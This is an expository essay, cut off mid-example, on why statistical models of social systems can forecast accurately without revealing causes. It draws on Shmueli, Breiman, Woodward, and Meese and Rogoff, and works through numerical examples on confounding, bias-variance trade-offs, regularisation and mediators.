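# Prediction and Explanation in Statistical Models of Social Systems: Why an Accurate Forecaster May Reveal Little About Causes

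## Predicting an outcome and explaining it

Statistical models of social systems relate an outcome, such as a vote, a school grade or a price, to other things researchers have measured. People use these models to forecast outcomes and to learn what produces them. A model can forecast an outcome well without showing what produces it, because a forecast needs only a reliable association between what the forecaster can see now and what happens later.

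A barometer is the standard example of something that predicts an outcome without causing it. Its reading drops before a storm, so a sailor can use it to forecast the weather. Falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle back up by hand would not prevent the storm.

Galit Shmueli (2010) points out in *To Explain or to Predict?* that missing entries in financial statements can help to predict fraudulent reporting, presumably because managers with something to hide leave them blank. If so, requiring companies to fill in every entry would make their statements more complete without reducing fraud. The missing entries are a proxy, a variable that does not cause an outcome but predicts it because it is associated with a cause.

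### Fitting a model and scoring its forecasts

Fitting a model means choosing its adjustable numbers so that its outputs come close to the outcomes in a dataset. The simplest case is a straight line, ŷ = b₀ + b₁x, where x is the input, y the true outcome and ŷ the model's estimate of it. Ordinary least squares picks the b₀ and b₁ that make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − ŷ)², as small as possible. The usual summary of the result is

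R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average outcome. An R² of 1 means that the model matches every case, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time.

A score from the same data used to estimate b₀ and b₁ overstates the model's accuracy, because fitting adjusts the line to chance features of that sample. Forecasters therefore keep some data, called holdout data, out of the fitting and use them to test the model. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to warn of high ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, and it had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. Breiman (2001), who consulted on the project, recalls in *Statistical Modeling* that the project used the first five years of data for fitting and held out the last two for testing. The final model raised too many false alarms, and he considers the project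 a failure. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation instead. They split the dataset into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. Both methods estimate out-of-sample accuracy, which is how close a model's predictions come to outcomes that were not used to fit it.

Researchers in many fields skip this step. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Seven of those contained a properly built or tested predictive model. A common mistake is to treat a high R² on the data used to fit a model as evidence that the model predicts well.

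Holdout testing protects against a model that has memorised its sample but not against one that relies on a proxy, because a proxy that predicts well in the fitting data will normally predict just as well in holdout data from the same population.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Distinguishing a predictor, such as a barometer reading, from a cause, such as air pressure, requires a second kind of probability. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)), a notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. Setting a variable from outside, as a policy or an experiment does, is called an intervention. The causal effect of X on Y is the change in Y that an intervention on X produces.

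A variable can help predict an outcome without causing it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have managers with something to hide. Fraud occurs at 50 of those 100 companies and at none of the others. Financial statements have gaps at 80 of the 100 and, through carelessness, at 120 of the other 900. The gaps have no effect on fraud, so half of the managers with something to hide commit it whether or not their statements have gaps.

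| | Companies with gaps | Companies without gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate on seeing the statements | 40 of 200, or 20% | 10 of 800, or 1.25% |
| Fraud rate if a regulator set all statements this way | 50 of 1,000, or 5% | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |

On sight, a company with gaps is sixteen times as likely to be fraudulent. The causal effect of the gaps is zero. Writing h for whether managers have something to hide, the two probabilities are

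P(Y | X = x) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) P(h | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) P(h)

and they differ only in the last term. Seeing gaps raises the chance that a company has something to hide from 10% to 40%. Putting gaps there by order leaves it at 10%. The second formula holds only if h covers every confounder, that is, every common cause that makes X and Y move together even if neither affects the other. In real data nobody hands the analyst a complete list.

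Researchers can establish that one thing causes another without knowing how. Suppose a trial shows that tutoring raises grades. The tutor may be teaching the pupils something, or the appointments may just get them to come to school. In the second case, attendance is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. Either explanation fits the trial's result, but at a school where everyone already attends, tutoring would help only if it teaches the pupils something. The causes and the steps by which they produce an outcome make up its mechanism, and knowing the mechanism lets researchers reason about schools that were not in the trial.

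Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, make this argument about social simulations in which language models stand in for people. Such a simulation can reproduce a pattern of behaviour through a process that no human uses. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly, but not in the way most people do. Without a plausible mechanism, they argue, a model's outputs usually deserve trust only as far as someone can check them against observed outcomes. Such checks may be enough for a weekly forecast, but they are little help with an untried policy, which has no outcomes to check against.

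### Aims and cultures in statistical modelling

Shmueli sorts statistical work by its aim. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal hypotheses about theoretical constructs. Predictive modelling uses a statistical model or an algorithm to predict new or future observations. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of the data compactly, with a loose causal theory or none, as when a regression is used only to measure the association between income and voter turnout.

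The constructs in the first definition are abstractions such as trust, poverty or well-being. A causal theory says that one construct, 𝒳, causes another, 𝒴, through some function ℱ. Because constructs can't be put into a regression, researchers choose measured stand-ins X and Y and a statistical model f, often of the form E(Y) = f(X), where E(Y) is the average outcome to expect. Shmueli gives the example of the hypothesis that health insurance affects demand for health services. The data include only a person's insurance status and number of visits to the doctor, not their true state of health, which may affect both. An explanatory modeller wants f to match ℱ and uses the data as a means to that end, while a predictive modeller is interested in X and Y themselves and will accept any f that forecasts well.

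Shmueli's account seems too narrow because it traces the whole difference between explaining and predicting to the gap between constructs and measurements. An accurate barometer measures a well-defined quantity, air pressure, yet its reading predicts a storm without explaining it. Her own list of differences also includes the contrast between causation and association, which would remain even with perfect measurement, and the fact that a deliberately simplified model can predict better than the true one when data are limited.

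Her example of online auctions shows how the aim affects which variables a model includes. In a study of 461 coin auctions on eBay, economists who wanted to know what determines the final price left out the number of bidders. It probably affects the price, but it depends on the bidders' own choices, and including it would distort the other estimates. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction does not have this problem and can use the number of bidders so far. But forecasters also need values for their variables in advance. This month's oil price may help to explain this month's airfares, but using that relationship to forecast next month's fares requires a forecast of next month's oil price.

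Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, with every model having some amount of each. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy predicts well but explains poorly, and navigators relied on it long after astronomers had shown it to be false. She places Darwin's theory of evolution high on explanation and low on prediction. She recommends reporting both qualities for any model, but only predictive accuracy can be measured directly, using holdout data. The usual measures of explanatory power, R² and statistical significance, measure association, as she acknowledges. How well a model explains depends on causal assumptions that none of these measures test.

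Nine years earlier, Breiman had made a different distinction, between two cultures of statisticians. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assume a particular random process inside the box, such as a linear regression, then estimate its parameters and check the fit. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any function that turns x into y, and judge it by its predictive accuracy. He put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought it had harmed the field. In one example he gave, a university statistician regressed faculty salaries on 25 variables and found the coefficient on gender significant at the 5% level. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear model suited the data. Breiman warned that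 such conclusions are about "the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He added that several models can fit equally well and still give different accounts of how the inputs relate to the response.

Breiman's warning about badly fitting models is sound, and his remedy helps with them, but it helps less with identifying causes. He proposed judging how well a model imitates nature by giving both the same x and comparing the outputs. A model that forecasts storms from barometer readings passes this test because the test uses only readings that occurred naturally. It doesn't show what would happen if someone moved the barometer's needle by hand.

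### The symmetry thesis and its counterexamples

For a time many philosophers of science denied that there was any deep difference between prediction and explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and statements of prior conditions. These premises must be true and testable, and the deduction must depend on the laws. They held that a prediction has the same form, except that the premises are supplied before the event rather than after it. Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis.

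Hempel and Oppenheim meant their account of explanation to cover social events. In the autumn of 1946, cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to a large speculator in New Orleans who began selling off his stocks, and to smaller ones who panicked and followed. Hempel and Oppenheim treated this explanation as a deduction with missing parts, in which the conditions are the speculators' holdings and the laws are those of supply and demand, plus some regularities about how people protect their money. They conceded that nobody could yet state such laws precisely, which made the explanation incomplete by their standard, as most explanations in social science are.

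In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divided the thesis into two claims. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, but he considered it an open question whether every adequate prediction is a potential explanation.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon collects the standard counterexamples to the converse in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), including the barometer and Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. With the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. At 45 degrees a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height and the angle explain the length. Anyone can use the same equation to deduce the height from the shadow and the angle with the same certainty, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres tall. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict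 the tides from the moon without knowing why the moon mattered.

Michael Scriven attacked the other half of the thesis in 1959, arguing that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without forecasting what will. Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, similarly finds that researchers who study the deep past often accept hypotheses about past events without successful predictions. In Scriven's best-known example, only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, but only about a quarter of them do. The best forecast for any one patient is therefore no paresis, even though syphilis explains the paresis when it does occur.

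Salmon notes that these cases do not refute the strict version of Hempel's claim, since a deduced conclusion always follows from its premises. They count against its extension to statistical laws, where Hempel required an explanation to show that the event was at least reasonably probable. Almost all explanations in social science fall under this statistical version. If losing a job raised a household's yearly risk of eviction from 2% to 4%, the best forecast for every household would still be no eviction, but job loss would explain many of the evictions.

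### Explanation as knowing what would change

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. Salmon first tried to replace it with statistical relevance, on which a factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability within some population. This account doesn't require the outcome to be highly probable, but it cannot recover causal direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a general counterexample, and the barometer is an instance of it. If pressure drives both the needle and the storm, the two are associated, but not among days with the same pressure. If instead the needle drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm, the pattern of association would be identical. But moving the needle by hand would bring on a storm only in the second case.

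James Woodward built an account of explanation on that difference, most fully in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his view, to explain an outcome is to give information about what would have happened if an intervention had made things different. An intervention on X must fix the value of X, overriding its usual causes; it must affect Y only through X; and it must be unrelated to any other causes of Y. A relationship is explanatory if it would continue to hold under at least some such interventions. The flagpole's height therefore explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, since sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, while shortening the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole's height.

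The account suits social science because it does not require exceptionless laws. A demand curve that holds only for moderate price changes in one country can still explain within those limits. Because an intervention is itself a causal notion, the account cannot define causation in non-causal terms, a limitation Woodward accepts. Some good explanations also do not seem to cite causes. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* repeats Peter Lipton's example of air force pilots who seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. The praise and criticism may have had no effect, since a more ordinary flight tends to follow an unusually good or bad one.

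Douglas thinks that philosophers overreacted when they dropped the symmetry thesis. She does not want to revive it, but she argues that a scientific explanation should generate new, testable predictions, and that one which generates none is suspect. Woodward's account partly meets this requirement. P(Y | do(X = x)) predicts how Y would be distributed if someone set X to x, and a well-designed experiment can show that prediction to be wrong. The sailor's forecast from the barometer does not predict what would happen if someone changed the reading.

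### Umbrellas and rain dances

Whether a decision-maker needs that kind of prediction depends on the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people with an interest in rain. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance; the other sees clouds and is considering an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, the second only whether rain is likely. Let π be the payoff, Y the rain and X₀ the decision. The value of a small change in the decision is

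dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct payoff from the decision. Its size depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the rain, so it requires a causal estimate. Many real decisions involve both terms, but taking an umbrella involves only the first because it has no effect on rain, and a rain dance involves only the second because it has no payoff apart from any rain it brings.

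Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. The operation is painful and its benefit builds up over time, so it is wasted on a patient who dies within months. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth the model ranked as riskiest, 24% died in that period. Choosing whom to operate on does not require knowing whether the variables cause death or merely accompany it.

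Even so, the calculation depends on causal knowledge. It assumes that surgery helps patients who live long enough, and it leaves out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of them. The article also uses earlier visits and treatments for joint pain to check that the riskiest patients were not the ones with most to gain. Similarly, carrying an umbrella makes sense only to somebody who knows that umbrellas keep rain off. Bail decisions, which the article also lists as a prediction problem, require causal knowledge too. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, reports that an algorithm's forecasts could reduce crime, but adds that realising the gain requires sound estimates of what would have happened under different decisions.

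The imaginary companies with gaps in their statements pose both kinds of problem. An inspector with time for 200 audits can catch 40 of the 50 frauds by auditing the 200 companies with gaps, whereas 200 random audits would catch about ten. If a legislator responds to the same figures by requiring every company to fill in the gaps, the law will prevent none of the frauds and will remove the inspector's best clue.

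## Why a false model can forecast better than the true one

Gaps in financial statements help forecast fraud without causing it. But a misleading model can also forecast well when every variable in it is a cause. When data are limited, a regression that leaves out some causes, or gets the size of the effects wrong, can forecast better than one with the correct form. The correct form has more coefficients to estimate, and each estimate adds some error.

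### Three sources of forecast error

Let the outcome be Y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average outcome for cases with inputs x, and ε is chance variation with mean zero and variance σ². A researcher fits a model f̂ to a sample and uses f̂(x) to forecast a new case. Imagine that a great many researchers do the same with samples of their own, and let E f̂(x) be the average of all their forecasts for that case. Any one researcher's error is then

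Y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − E f̂(x)] + [E f̂(x) − f̂(x)]

Squaring this and averaging over samples and new outcomes gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the new case's ε is unrelated to anyone's sample and the last bracket has a mean of zero by definition. What remains is the expected squared prediction error:

E(Y − f̂(x))² = σ² + [f(x) − E f̂(x)]² + E[f̂(x) − E f̂(x)]²

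The first term is irreducible noise, which would remain even if a researcher knew f exactly. The second is squared bias, where bias is how far the forecasts are off on average because the model has the wrong form. The third is estimation variance, which is how much the researchers' forecasts vary because their samples differ. The explanatory modeller Shmueli describes wants as little bias as possible, whereas a forecaster wants the smallest total and will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

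### When leaving out a cause improves the forecast

In an appendix, Shmueli gives the exact condition for linear regression, which she takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley. Suppose the true model is y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + ε. X₁ is a table of the predictors that the researcher keeps, with one row per case, and X₂ is a table of the q predictors that the researcher leaves out. β₁ and β₂ are their true coefficients. Adding up over the cases in the sample, each estimated coefficient contributes σ² to the estimation variance, so leaving out q of them saves qσ². It also adds squared bias, and the shorter regression forecasts better when the saving is larger:

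qσ² > β₂'X₂'(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The prime swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. H₁ = X₁(X₁'X₁)⁻¹X₁' replaces any column of numbers with its best linear fit from the predictors in X₁. So (I − H₁)X₂ is the part of the omitted predictors that the remaining ones cannot reproduce, and the right-hand side measures how much that part contributes to the outcome. Four conditions favour omission: noisy data, small coefficients on the omitted predictors, high correlation among the predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range in the omitted variables.

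Suppose that a pupil's test score y depends on how much the pupil reads at home, x₁, and writes at home, x₂. The two go together because some households encourage both, but neither affects the other. All three variables are measured from their averages, and x₁ and x₂ are standardised to have a variance of 1. The true equation is

y = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + ε

with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, and σ² = 4. In a sample of 50 pupils, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.4² × 50 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.52. The left-hand side is 4, so dropping x₂ improves the forecast. However, the expected coefficient on reading becomes 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36, because it now includes most of the effect of the writing that goes with it. A school that got its pupils to read more without writing more could expect a gain of 1 per unit, not 1.36. The full regression forecasts better only with more than about 132 pupils,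 where 0.4² × n × 0.19 passes 4.

In a sample this small, the shorter regression also estimates the reading effect better, despite its bias. The root-mean-square error of its coefficient is 0.46, compared with 0.65 for the full regression, whose estimates are right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample. The shorter regression misleads a researcher who treats it as true. With 130 pupils, it would still forecast better, but its 95% confidence interval for the reading effect would run on average from about 1.02 to 1.70, which excludes the true value. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 warning that "a parsimonious but less true model can have a higher predictive validity".

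### Ridge and lasso regression

Dropping a variable is a crude way to trade bias for variance. Regularisation does it by degrees, with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣb²

and the lasso replaces Σb² with Σ|b|, the sum of their absolute sizes. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, so they pick whatever amount of bias gives the best forecasts.

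Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero but rarely to exactly zero, while the lasso removes some predictors altogether. With one standardised predictor, 50 cases and λ = 20, the lasso moves the estimate towards zero by up to 0.2, stopping if it reaches zero, so 0.5 becomes 0.3 and 0.15 becomes 0. When predictors are correlated, a slight change in the data can change which ones the lasso removes.

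Applied to the 50 pupils with λ = 10, ridge regression forecasts better than either of the earlier regressions:

| | Expected coefficient on reading | Expected coefficient on writing | Expected squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation, if known | 1 | 0.4 | 4.00 |
| Full regression | 1 | 0.4 | 4.16 |
| Regression without writing | 1.36 | none | 4.11 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 4.10 |

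Of the two methods that improve on the full regression, one overestimates the coefficient on reading and the other underestimates it. One estimate is nearly twice the other, yet the forecasts are almost equally accurate because noise makes up most of the error in every row. Prediction error therefore gives a researcher very little basis for choosing between the two estimates of how much reading matters.

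### The prediction-explanation fallacy

In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) gives this name to a common error in which researchers use a model optimised for prediction as an explanation without considering the trade-offs of that optimisation.

Del Giudice's clearest example is a study by Luo and colleagues, who trained a classifier to distinguish men's brains from women's by the shape of the cortex. It was right 97% of the time. They then used the classifier's weights to map the main differences, which appeared only in scattered regions. But their method assumed that most features carry no weight, so it would tend to produce a map like that even if the real differences were widespread. He finds a similar problem in psychology, where researchers draw networks of psychiatric symptoms and use a form of the lasso to remove weak links. A network with few links is then poor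 evidence that the symptoms themselves have few links.

Statisticians may assume that most effects are zero, a strategy they call the "bet on sparsity", because models with few non-zero coefficients often forecast well even when many small causes are at work. This is a sensible reason for choosing a forecasting method, but it doesn't support the claim that the causes are few.

Del Giudice thinks regularised models can still be useful for explanation. If only a few causes matter, the lasso can filter out noise and bring a model closer to the truth. In Bayesian terms, a ridge penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the coefficients follow a normal distribution around zero, and a lasso penalty is equivalent to a prior with a sharper peak at zero. A researcher with independent evidence for such a prior can defend the shrinkage as part of the explanation. The shrinkage is much harder to defend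 if the researcher chose the penalty only because it did best in cross-validation.

*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) offers a stronger counterargument, based on simulations of generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Among models that shared an unbiased causal model, those that predicted better out of sample also gave better causal estimates in almost every scenario. Their estimates had less bias and less total error, and the models were better at telling real effects from absent ones. When the shared causal model was biased, better prediction sometimes went with worse estimates. So better prediction can help a researcher choose between, say, two ways of modelling the noise, once the causal assumptions are right. It does not justify dropping writing from the pupils' equation, because that changes the causal assumptions.

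Very large models complicate the argument. As a model gains coefficients, its prediction error usually falls and then rises, but it can fall again once there are more coefficients than data points, a pattern called double descent. Neural networks of this kind can have both low bias and low variance. Del Giudice accepts that they may represent a phenomenon accurately, though in a form too complicated for anyone to interpret. However, he counts the accurate description of associations as a kind of explanation, and such a description can be free of bias and still rely on proxies. He says that only explicit causal reasoning can deal with that problem.

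### Exchange rates and the no-change forecast

The argument so far assumes that the true relations stay fixed. In economics they often change, which gives false models a second advantage. The best-known case concerns exchange rates. In the 1970s economists explained the value of the dollar by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and their models fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared three of these models with a forecast that the rate next month or next year will equal today's. That is the best forecast if the rate follows a random walk, in which every change is unpredictable.

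Meese and Rogoff called the three models structural because the theories behind them describe causal relations that are meant to hold when other parts of the economy change, but the equations they fitted each combined several such relations. Their monthly data began in March 1973. They made their first forecasts from November 1976 and re-estimated every model each month until June 1981. They also gave the models the actual later values of money, income and interest rates, an advantage no real forecaster has.

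In the main comparison, none of the models had a lower root-mean-square error than the no-change forecast for the dollar against the mark, pound or yen, or for a trade-weighted average of currencies. In another version, which used price levels in place of the monetary variables, the no-change forecast of the dollar–mark rate a year ahead had a typical error of 13.0%, compared with 15.3%, 16.9% and 17.5% for the models. A few variants beat the no-change forecast for particular currencies and horizons, mostly by small margins. The no-change forecast was not accurate either, with a typical error of 18.3% for the yen a year ahead.

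The no-change forecast has no coefficients to estimate, so estimation variance could explain why the models failed to beat it. To test this, Meese and Rogoff took the models' coefficients from theory and earlier research in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), and estimated only the intercept. The models still failed to beat the no-change forecast at horizons under a year, and Meese and Rogoff concluded that sampling error was not the main problem. They suspected relations that changed over time, poor measures of expectations and mistakes in the theories, but could not say how much each contributed.

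### What later tests found

Forty years of further tests have weakened the result but have not overturned it. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed the literature, ran new tests and concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable "depends" on the predictor, period, horizon and method. The models that did best were linear and had few coefficients to estimate, as the bias–variance split would suggest, but even these tended to succeed only in some countries and for short periods.

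More recently, Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, used 70 predictors to beat the no-change forecast. They averaged the forecasts of a neural network and an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Over about 25 years, the mean squared error of this average was 1.86% lower than that of the no-change forecast. To reduce variance, they forced each predictor to have the same effect in every country, a restriction they thought unlikely to be exactly true.

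Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, tested whether the method alone could produce such gains by using only two standard sets of predictors. With short training periods, ridge regression on 12,000 transformed features cut the squared error by up to 97% compared with ordinary least squares. It beat the no-change forecast for a few currencies, including the yen, but not on average across the eight currencies, whatever the strength of the penalty. Regularisation greatly reduced estimation variance, but it could not make up for predictors that carried so little information.

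Other economists doubt that a theory should have to beat the no-change forecast. Engel, Mark and West (2008) argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that this test is too strict, because the models themselves imply that exchange rates are hard to forecast. If today's rate already reflects what traders expect of future interest rates and inflation, it will move mainly in response to news, which by definition nobody can forecast. On this view, a true theory could easily fail to beat a forecast of no change.

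Engel has since found that the theories do better on newer data. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2025) fits a standard model, with added measures of global risk and demand for safe assets, to monthly changes in the dollar since 1999. The model has an R² of 0.25 to 0.40 for seven of the nine currencies. This mostly tests explanation rather than forecasting, because the model uses interest rates and risk measures from the same month as the change. The model fits poorly for the 1970s to 1990s. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to central banks' more credible control of inflation, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations to move currencies. If they are right, the models of the 1970s failed partly because of the period in which Meese and Rogoff tested them.

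### Why adaptive models survive breaks

The econometrician David Hendry has developed a general account of how a false model can forecast better than the true one when conditions change. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, assume that every economic forecaster uses a model that is wrong in some unknown way. If a model omits a variable whose average stays the same, its forecasts will be less precise but still right on average. Serious forecast failures come from location shifts, which are sudden changes in the average level around which a variable moves.

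Suppose that unemployment in some country has a long-run average of 4%, and that each year it closes half of any gap between its current level and that average. A forecaster has the correct equation. Then the long-run average jumps to 8%, and the forecaster does not know. Leaving out chance variation, the next three years look like this:

| Year after the shift | Actual rate | Forecast from the old equation | No-change forecast |
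|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.5% | 7% |

Both forecasts miss the shift by two points. After that, the errors of the no-change forecast halve each year, but the old equation stays two points too low because it still predicts a return towards 4%. The old equation was exactly true until the shift, and its speed of adjustment is still right. The no-change forecast uses no theory of unemployment, but it starts from the latest figure, which reflects most of the shift.

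This adaptability makes the no-change forecast less accurate when nothing shifts. With ordinary chance variation added to the example, its mean squared error in stable years is a third higher than the true equation's. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* likewise finds that using random-walk forecasts reduces accuracy when there is no break, or when the break comes too late to foresee, but improves it once the break has happened. Clements and Hendry therefore look for ways to make causal models more adaptive. A common method is to add a model's latest error to its next forecast, which would raise the old equation's second-year forecast from 5% to 7%.

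Location shifts probably explain only part of what Meese and Rogoff found. An uncorrected shift produces a run of errors in the same direction, and their models did err systematically when they did not allow for errors that persist from month to month. With that allowance, the errors mostly balanced out, although shifts in opposite directions could also have produced that balance. The corrected models still did not beat the random walk's no-change forecast. Meese and Rogoff also warned that unstable relations do not automatically explain why a random walk should forecast better. Hendry's account does not depend on why relations shift. One influential explanation for these shifts, the Lucas critique, is that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

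### What larger samples cure

More data can remove the advantage that false models get from estimation variance. With 5,000 pupils instead of 50 and the same penalty of λ = 10, ridge regression would give expected coefficients of 0.99 for reading and 0.41 for writing, close to the true 1 and 0.4. Del Giudice notes that regularisation therefore matters less in large datasets. Meese and Rogoff expected a true structural model, properly estimated, to forecast better than a random walk in a large enough sample.

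A larger sample does not correct the coefficient on reading if nobody has measured writing. Its expected value stays at 1.36 however many pupils there are, and the estimates only cluster more tightly around that wrong number. With 10,000 pupils, the researcher would be far more certain of this number, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.32 to 1.40.

When relations change over time, a larger sample can mean relying on older data. Collecting 132 monthly observations takes eleven years, so an economist may not be able to get that many from a single monetary regime.

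## Accurate forecasts from variables that are not causes

A regression that omits writing overstates the effect of reading, but it gets the direction of that effect right. Other predictors forecast an outcome accurately even though they have no effect on it or affect it in the opposite direction.

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it because a confounder drives both, because the outcome affects the variable, or because the data cover only cases selected on something that both influence. A predictor that does affect the outcome can appear to have no effect if the model includes a mediator.

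### Why tutoring can predict low grades

Suppose that a school offers weekly tutoring and invites pupils from families in hardship first. Let U be a pupil's hardship, X the hours of tutoring, M the mid-year grade and Y the final grade, each expressed as a difference from its average:

X = U + e

M = 0.5X − U

Y = M + n

Hardship has a variance of 1. The term e is chance variation in attendance, with a variance of 0.25, and n is luck in the final exam, with a variance of 0.03. In a causal diagram, arrows run from hardship to tutoring, from both to the mid-year grade, and from the mid-year grade to the final grade. An extra hour of tutoring adds 0.5 to the final grade.

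A researcher who regresses final grades on tutoring alone gets a coefficient of −0.3, with an R² of about 0.33. The coefficient is negative because it combines two effects. Each extra hour of tutoring raises the grade by 0.5, but students who get an extra hour also have, on average, 0.8 more units of hardship, which lower the grade by 0.8. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives a similar example of confounding. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but aptitude may account for both, so the pattern is no reason for a struggling student to work less.

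Holdout data from the same school would reproduce the −0.3, and forecasts based on tutoring's true effect would do worse in a holdout test. A forecaster who used tutoring alone, with its true effect of 0.5, would predict the highest grades for the pupils in the most hardship. The R² of those forecasts would be about −2, so their squared errors would be about three times as large as those from guessing the average for everyone.

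### Hotel prices and occupancy

Debt collectors send letters to households that are behind on their bills, so receiving the letters predicts that a household is behind. This is called reverse causation because the outcome causes the predictor, so stopping the letters would not reduce what the household owes. Such a predictor is useful to a forecaster who can observe it before learning the outcome.

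Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, describes a hotel chain that wants to estimate how full its competitors are. They keep their occupancy private but post their prices, and a high price is a good sign of a full hotel because hotels tend to raise prices as they fill up. The chain then wants to know how raising its own prices by 5% in all circumstances would affect its occupancy. If it relied on the same pattern, it would wrongly predict higher occupancy, because high prices and full hotels occur together in the data.

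Real hotel data have this pattern. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* attributes the positive correlation between prices and sales to managers who raise prices when demand is high. Demand is a confounder too, since a local festival fills rooms and leads managers to charge more. Athey points out that any model with the true, negative effect of price will fit such data worse than a model without it. The model with the true effect will do better only when the hotel changes its prices. Few people would misread the hotel data, because they already know that higher prices put customers off, but a researcher studying a less familiar relationship has no such knowledge.

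### How a mediator hides an effect

The school could forecast final grades better by adding the mid-year grade to its regression. The R² rises from 0.33 to 0.91, and the coefficient on tutoring becomes exactly zero. The zero is correct for forecasting, because tutoring affects the final grade only by raising the mid-year grade. Once the mid-year grade is known, the hours of tutoring add no information about the final grade. But each hour of tutoring still raises the final grade by half a point, so a head teacher who closed the scheme because of the zero coefficient would be making a mistake.

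If the school had measured hardship, it could have used that instead of the mid-year grade:

| Predictors of the final grade | Coefficient on tutoring | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| Tutoring and mid-year grade | 0 | 0.91 |
| Tutoring and hardship | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The last two regressions give identical forecasts because tutoring and hardship together determine the mid-year grade, but only the last gives the effect of tutoring. To choose it, the researcher has to know that tutoring comes after hardship and before the mid-year grade, which neither R² shows.

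Mediators cause the same problem in studies of discrimination. If a university promotes women less often than equally qualified men and pays by rank, gender affects salary through rank. A regression of salary on gender and rank might show no gap, because it compares only people of the same rank. The salary regression that Breiman criticised had 25 variables. If rank was one of them, the gender coefficient would not have included the effect of any discrimination in promotion.

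### Asthma and pneumonia

In one well-known medical case, the model omitted the mediator. In the mid-1990s a large American project tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

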